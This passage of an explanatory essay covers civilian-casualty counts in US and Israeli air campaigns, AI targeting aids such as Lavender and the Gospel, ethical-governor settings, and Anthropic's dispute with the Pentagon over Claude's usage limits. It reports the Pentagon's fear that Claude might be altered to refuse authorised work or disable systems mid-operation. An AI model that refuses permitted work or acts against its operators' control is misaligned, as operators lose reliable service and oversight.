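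The official figure can also change long after the event. As late as December 2025, Airwars' *U.S. Forces in Yemen* listed 13 civilian deaths confirmed by the United States, while Airwars estimated 443 to 642. In August 2026 the Pentagon told Congress that three strikes in April 2025 had killed 153 civilians, according to Washington Examiner's *US killed 153 civilians in three strikes on Yemen in 2025* (2026). The Pentagon was still reviewing 15 other incidents.

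Independent counts of deaths in that campaign are higher. Middle East Eye (2025) gives Airwars' figure as at least 224, and Costs of War, a research project at Brown University, counts 208, based partly on site visits. The Pentagon's 153 is one more than the Yemen Data Project's 84 deaths at Ras Isa and the Houthis' 68 at Saada combined. If those were two of the Pentagon's three strikes, the counts largely agree on the worst attacks and disagree about smaller ones that are harder to investigate.

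Costs of War counts only five civilian deaths in the first Yemen campaign, while the Yemen Data Project counts 21. The total rose about 42-fold in the second campaign according to Costs of War, and about 11-fold according to the Yemen Data Project. Both show a steep increase, but the exact multiple is unreliable because the first campaign's counts are so small.

Counting the dead can take months, even for a single building. Early reports from Minab gave tolls of up to 175. In April, an Iranian prosecutor reduced the official figure from 168 to 156, including an unborn child. Airwars does not accept a government's list until it finds independent sources for the names. It initially confirmed 152 deaths, then 157 after further research. This caution guards against propaganda, but it will leave out some victims in places where nobody posts names or speaks to reporters.

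Monitors can err in the other direction. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* argues that Airwars' broad criteria for Somalia probably attribute some other forces' strikes to the United States. This would inflate the number of American strikes and possibly the number of deaths, so it could raise or lower the deaths per strike.

The effect of AI is even harder to measure. Shabibi analysed early American use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm, but the Pentagon keeps secret how many strikes Maven assisted. Researchers therefore can't compare strikes with and without it. They can only compare the years before and after it arrived, and other things changed in those years. The military may not have the information either. After Airwars (2026) and The Independent investigated the death of a 20-year-old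 student in Iraq, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes. A report quoted in the UK Defence Journal raises a similar difficulty about recent campaigns, in which faster software arrived at the same time as the cuts to civilian-protection staff.

Even with better counts, guided and unguided weapons would be hard to compare, because air forces tend to choose guided weapons for their accuracy when civilians are close by. Suppose guided bombs kill one civilian per strike in a city, and unguided bombs kill one in every ten strikes in a desert. A simple comparison makes the guided bombs look ten times as dangerous, though unguided ones might have killed five people per strike in the same city. A defender of guided weapons would compare the one death with those five, but a critic who thinks the air force would otherwise have stayed away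 from the city would compare it with none.

Armies could narrow this disagreement by recording the weapon, type of target, surroundings, expected deaths and known deaths for every strike, and whether software proposed the target. Researchers could then compare similar strikes. Planners' records of rejected targets would be just as useful, because they would show which attacks went ahead only after a more accurate weapon became available. The defence bills before Congress in October 2026 would require much less. The House version would make the Pentagon give a committee its Minab report within 30 days of finishing it, and the Senate version also covers other investigations of civilian harm. Neither would cover strikes that harmed no civilians, which researchers need to calculate a rate of civilian harm.

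## Who sets the limits, and do they hold in war?

Somebody has to choose an army's limits before the first strike, although records of strikes can later show that those limits were too loose. An ethical governor would enforce whatever limits its owner entered. In a design like Arkin's, four settings largely determine what it does: the level of certainty required about a target, the number of civilian deaths allowed, which places are protected, and who can override the system.

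Suppose two armies buy identical governors, and each wants to bomb a man in a block of flats. The software estimates an 80 per cent probability that he is a fighter. Planners expect nine civilian deaths, and the blast would damage a small clinic next door.

| Setting | First army | Second army |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty needed | 95 per cent | 75 per cent |
| Most civilian deaths allowed | 3 | 20 |
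| Clinic | On the protected list | Not on the list |
| Who can override a block | Two officers, with a legal review | The officer on duty |

The first governor blocks the attack for three reasons and the second permits it, although both run the same code correctly. If the first army raised its casualty limit to 20, the attack would still fail the other two tests, so an inspector would have to see all the settings together to tell what the governor would permit. In Arkin's design, two people must agree to change a law-of-war rule, and an operator can switch a rule off with an "active" flag, but they all work for the army that wants to attack.

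### Lavender and the Gospel

The fullest public account of how limits can loosen in war is about two Israeli decision-support systems used in Gaza. Lavender marks people as suspected militants, and the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings to bomb. Officers approve the targets, so neither system is an autonomous weapon.

The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender in April 2024 in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*. The army designed the software to mark suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including low-ranking ones. It marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. Officers had sweeping approval to adopt its lists without examining the raw intelligence or finding out why it had marked someone.

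One of Abraham's sources said that staff often acted only as a "rubber stamp". In an extract published by Longreads (2024), this source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. At that speed, one person could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At ten minutes a name, it would take about three years. Nobody has shown that the army reviewed every name in 20 seconds, but careful review of a list that long would take a lot of staff time.

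Checking that a target is male catches a mistake only when the person is not male. Suppose the software wrongly marked 3,700 people, one in ten of the names on its list, and nine-tenths of those people were men. The check would remove 370 names and leave the other 3,330.

According to The Conversation, +972 had earlier reported that the Gospel generated targets "almost automatically". A third system, Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerted the army when a marked man returned home, often to his family. He may be easier to find there, but an attack on his home endangers everyone he lives with, so the army could approve many such attacks only if it allowed a high number of civilian deaths.

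Israel's military had raised that number on the first day of the war. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, reports that the military leadership issued an order at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 that let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. Airwars notes that this covered strikes on relatively low-level members of Hamas. The limit could be higher for more important targets, because the high command approved some riskier strikes itself. By comparison, the median officer in the survey by Statman and colleagues would have accepted 50 civilian deaths to destroy an enemy's general staff headquarters.

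The army also removed a limit on how many civilians its strikes could endanger in a day, according to a Reuters summary in Dawn. This was the only reported limit on the total across strikes. Airwars documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, though death tolls don't show how many deaths the planners expected.

The Israeli army disputed this account of Lavender in 2024, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants and that the system was a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence. On the casualty rules, it acknowledged to the New York Times that the rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but said its forces had consistently used lawful means and methods, according to Country News.

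The claims about Lavender rest on six intelligence officers, whom +972 Magazine (2024) identifies only by an initial, and only one of them gave the figure of 20 seconds. The limit of 20 civilians has broader support. The New York Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped choose or vet targets, and the army acknowledged changing its rules, but not the number itself. The limit is also the most important finding for a governor, because a governor would have enforced a limit of 20 in the same way as a limit of two.

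### The American threshold

The American military has repeatedly changed its non-combatant casualty value, the threshold above which a strike needs higher approval. The values are usually classified, so some of the figures are second-hand. They come from BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*, from Defense Daily and, for Afghanistan in 2017, from an opinion article published that year in the Los Angeles Times.

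| War | Reported value |
|---|---|
| Iraq, 2003 | 30 |
| Iraq, after 2010 | 6 |
| Afghanistan, during the troop surge | As low as 1 |
| Iraq and Syria, 2015 | 0 |
| Iraq, 2016 | 5 |
| Afghanistan, 2017 | 0 |
| All wars since 2018 | None in doctrine |

The proportionality rule stayed the same during these years, but politics and strategy changed. The threshold for Afghanistan was zero because civilian deaths damaged relations with the Afghan government. Military Times (2016) linked the greater tolerance for civilian deaths in the war on Islamic State to a new strategy of retaking cities and hunting leaders. A threshold that only decides who approves a strike can reasonably reflect such concerns, but soldiers may treat it as permission to strike. An intelligence official told BuzzFeed News that he or she had heard a drone operator say, "As long as it's under 10, we're good to take the shot."

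Numerical limits on civilian deaths began partly as a way to get attacks approved, according to the account of Peter Gersten, a retired air force colonel. He told Defense Daily that a drone found the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar, on the first night of the war in Afghanistan in 2001, but a military lawyer stopped the strike because nobody could prove that the four people around Omar were bodyguards. Some months later, Central Command held a conference to agree on limits in advance, so that a commander with a limit of six could attack despite a lawyer's doubts about four people.

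The limit also seems to have been easy to exceed. When Gersten needed authority for 15 civilian deaths in the war on Islamic State, he would wake the head of Central Command, Lloyd Austin, who agreed "100 times out of 100". A rule that sends hard cases to a senior officer offers little protection if he never refuses. Still, Gersten's recollection does not show how many requests officers never made because they did not want to wake a general.

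The Pentagon dropped the values from its doctrine in 2018 and said they were neither effective nor useful. Marc Garlasco, who chose targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, gave Defense Daily a reason to agree. His team had estimated civilian deaths from old census figures, and the military did not check its predictions against the number of people it killed. Chris Woods, then the director of Airwars, thought that low values had protected civilians and had made commanders consider who was on the ground. David Deptula, a retired general, argued that a value of zero gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

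Bad estimates are a reason to investigate more strikes, and a value of zero is a reason to choose another number, but neither objection requires an army to have no number at all. Without a number, outsiders have less to inspect. By 2026 Defence Secretary Hegseth was boasting that American forces had "maximum authorities" in Iran, according to The New York Times' *Pete Hegseth boasts of ‘maximum’ engagement from US in Iran*.

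### The Pentagon's civilian-harm office

The quality of a list of protected places depends on the people who maintain it. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan of 133 actions to reduce civilian harm, and the next year it opened the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trained staff and studied past mistakes. Specialists in the wider programme were supposed to map where civilians lived and to update the No Strike List before a war began.

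Early in 2025 Hegseth asked the military's top commanders about cutting the civilian-protection programme. According to ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), all of them wanted to keep it in some form. Nine chose the mildest of his three options, which would have cut 65 per cent of the staff, and two asked to keep everyone. Central Command warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets. By the start of the war with Iran, the programme had shrunk from just under 200 people to about two dozen.

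ProPublica reported in an earlier article that critics of the programme thought that the law of war and ordinary targeting procedures already protected civilians and that extra oversight could make commanders hesitate. The commanders' answers count against this view, since commanders were the people the oversight would have slowed down.

The programme also had faults before the cuts. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found that hiring was slow and that the programme's steering committee gave poor guidance and did not say who was responsible for each action until December 2024. Even so, the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives by February 2025. Then work stalled, and the Army stopped paying for a database of civilian harm that was due to open that October. The inspector general warned that the department might no longer comply with a civilian-harm policy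 that federal law requires.

Congress had also required the Center by law, and the Pentagon could not close it without Congress's consent. The Pentagon instead cut the Center's staff from 40 to nine, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). In May 2026 the head of Central Command said he knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties, out of 13,629 munitions used.

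The Center's staff also developed an AI assistant that reportedly cut the time needed to assess the civilian surroundings by 97 per cent in an Army exercise, which would reduce a ten-hour job to 18 minutes. That speed could let a small team examine many more targets, but the published account does not include how many schools or clinics the assistant missed.

The Pentagon may restore part of the programme. In April 2026 its policy chief, Elbridge Colby, proposed a staff of 70, and the commanders supported him. In August ProPublica still described the revival as a possibility. The next month the United States sent no delegation when a group it had co-founded met at NATO headquarters to discuss protecting civilians (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

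### When the supplier sets a limit

A company that sells software to an army may want its own limits on how the army uses it. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, has spent much of 2026 in a dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

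Anthropic argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). The Pentagon held that a private company should not constrain military action. Government lawyers added that the restrictions could leave commanders unsure what Claude would do and might disable military systems during an operation (The Daily Record, *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting*, 2026).

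Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept his terms, and it refused on 26 February. In March he designated the company a supply-chain risk, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts. The designation barred Claude from the Pentagon's systems and from its contractors' work for the department, although the military kept using Claude in the bombing of Iran while looking for a replacement.

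The courts have split over Hegseth's two designations, which relied on different laws. In August a federal judge in California struck down one as illegal retaliation for the company's public views. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but said the case depended on what the company did, not why, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to refuse authorised work.

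The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The majority relied instead on the company's control over training and possible updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not decided two days later, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely. The same day, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said the company was "definitely" still a risk. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that the company's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. That list is longer than the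 two restrictions Anthropic says it kept.

After the appeals court's ruling, the Pentagon could use similar reasoning to stop buying from a manufacturer that locked a low casualty limit into a weapon's governor so that the army could not change it. But the case is about which suppliers the Pentagon may exclude, and it does not prevent Congress from requiring the same lock in every weapon the military buys.

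### Small changes, opposite behaviour

An owner who controls the settings can loosen a robot's limits or, worse, make it aggressive. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) report three experiments with a robot built to behave ethically. They found it remarkably easy to modify the robot to behave competitively or even aggressively. They attribute this to both kinds of robot needing the same abilities. To protect a person, a robot has to predict what would harm them, and an owner with other aims can use the same prediction to cause the harm.

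The experiments did not involve weapons. A governor that can only block attacks could not start one, however badly somebody altered it, but its map of hospitals and shelters could guide an attacker. Guha and Galliott saw the same danger in lists of protected sites. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that engineers cannot prevent such misuse and that legislation will be needed.

### Can anyone check the settings?

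Defenders of governors can reply that software at least leaves evidence when somebody changes it. A soldier may not accurately remember afterwards how certain he needed to be before firing, but a governor's threshold is a number in a file, which can also record who changed it and when. A prosecutor could use that record to show, for example, that a general lowered the threshold from 0.95 to 0.75 on the eve of an offensive. Investigators could also run a disputed strike through the settings in force at the time to see which rule let it pass.

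Engineers can also check whether software obeys its settings. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes a model of a robot's ethical software and the use of model checking, in which a program works through the states the model can reach. The check confirmed that the robot would choose actions that kept people out of harm's way whenever it could. But someone else has to decide the robot's priorities before the check is run. Model checking could establish that a governor never exceeds a limit of 20 deaths, but it couldn't establish that this limit is acceptable.

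The Israeli order supports the defenders in one respect. Reporters could establish what the army had changed, and even the hour, because its leaders had issued an order with a specific number in it. But a written limit makes an army accountable only if somebody outside the army can read it, and the public learned of this order more than 14 months later, only because soldiers and officials talked.

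Publishing an army's settings immediately could help enemies avoid strikes. A former senior military official told BuzzFeed News that once a president promises not to strike when civilians are present, a militant will never travel without a woman in the front seat and a child in the back. An army could delay publication, but it might be tempted to edit the settings first. A digital fingerprint would expose any edits. It is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters even one character. If the army published the fingerprint on the first day of a war and the file two years later, anyone could check whether the two matched. Inspectors would still have to verify that the weapons had used that file.

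Arkin's two-person rule would be stronger if one of the two were outside the chain of command. A military lawyer may not be independent enough, since Hegseth fired the services' top lawyers a month after he took office. A law could require outside approval for any loosening of the weapon's limits, with a short emergency exception that triggers an automatic report to legislators. The law that required the Center of Excellence did not keep it staffed, so this one would also need a penalty, such as a ban on using the weapon until inspectors had approved the change.

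Inspectors would also need to know what happened on the ground. If a governor's log shows 40 predicted civilian deaths over 100 strikes and investigators find 200, either the estimates or the identifications are badly wrong. Nobody can make that comparison if the army rarely investigates its strikes. Larry Lewis of CNA told Defense Daily that comparing predicted and actual harm was practical and necessary, because the two had differed.

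Since September 2026, the Pentagon has required teams that write software with AI to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The Pentagon is much more secretive about targeting. The 2022 plan told the Joint Staff to standardise the words that different parts of the military use for levels of certainty, and the inspector general found that the Joint Staff's work on this might fall short. The inspector general's February 2026 review of targeting terminology is classified, with no redacted version.

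Even an inspector with full access may lack the power to force changes. The inspector general recommended that the Pentagon draw up a plan to comply with the law on civilian harm. The under secretary for policy did not agree that the Pentagon needed one, and the inspector general could only mark the recommendation "unresolved" and ask him for more details.
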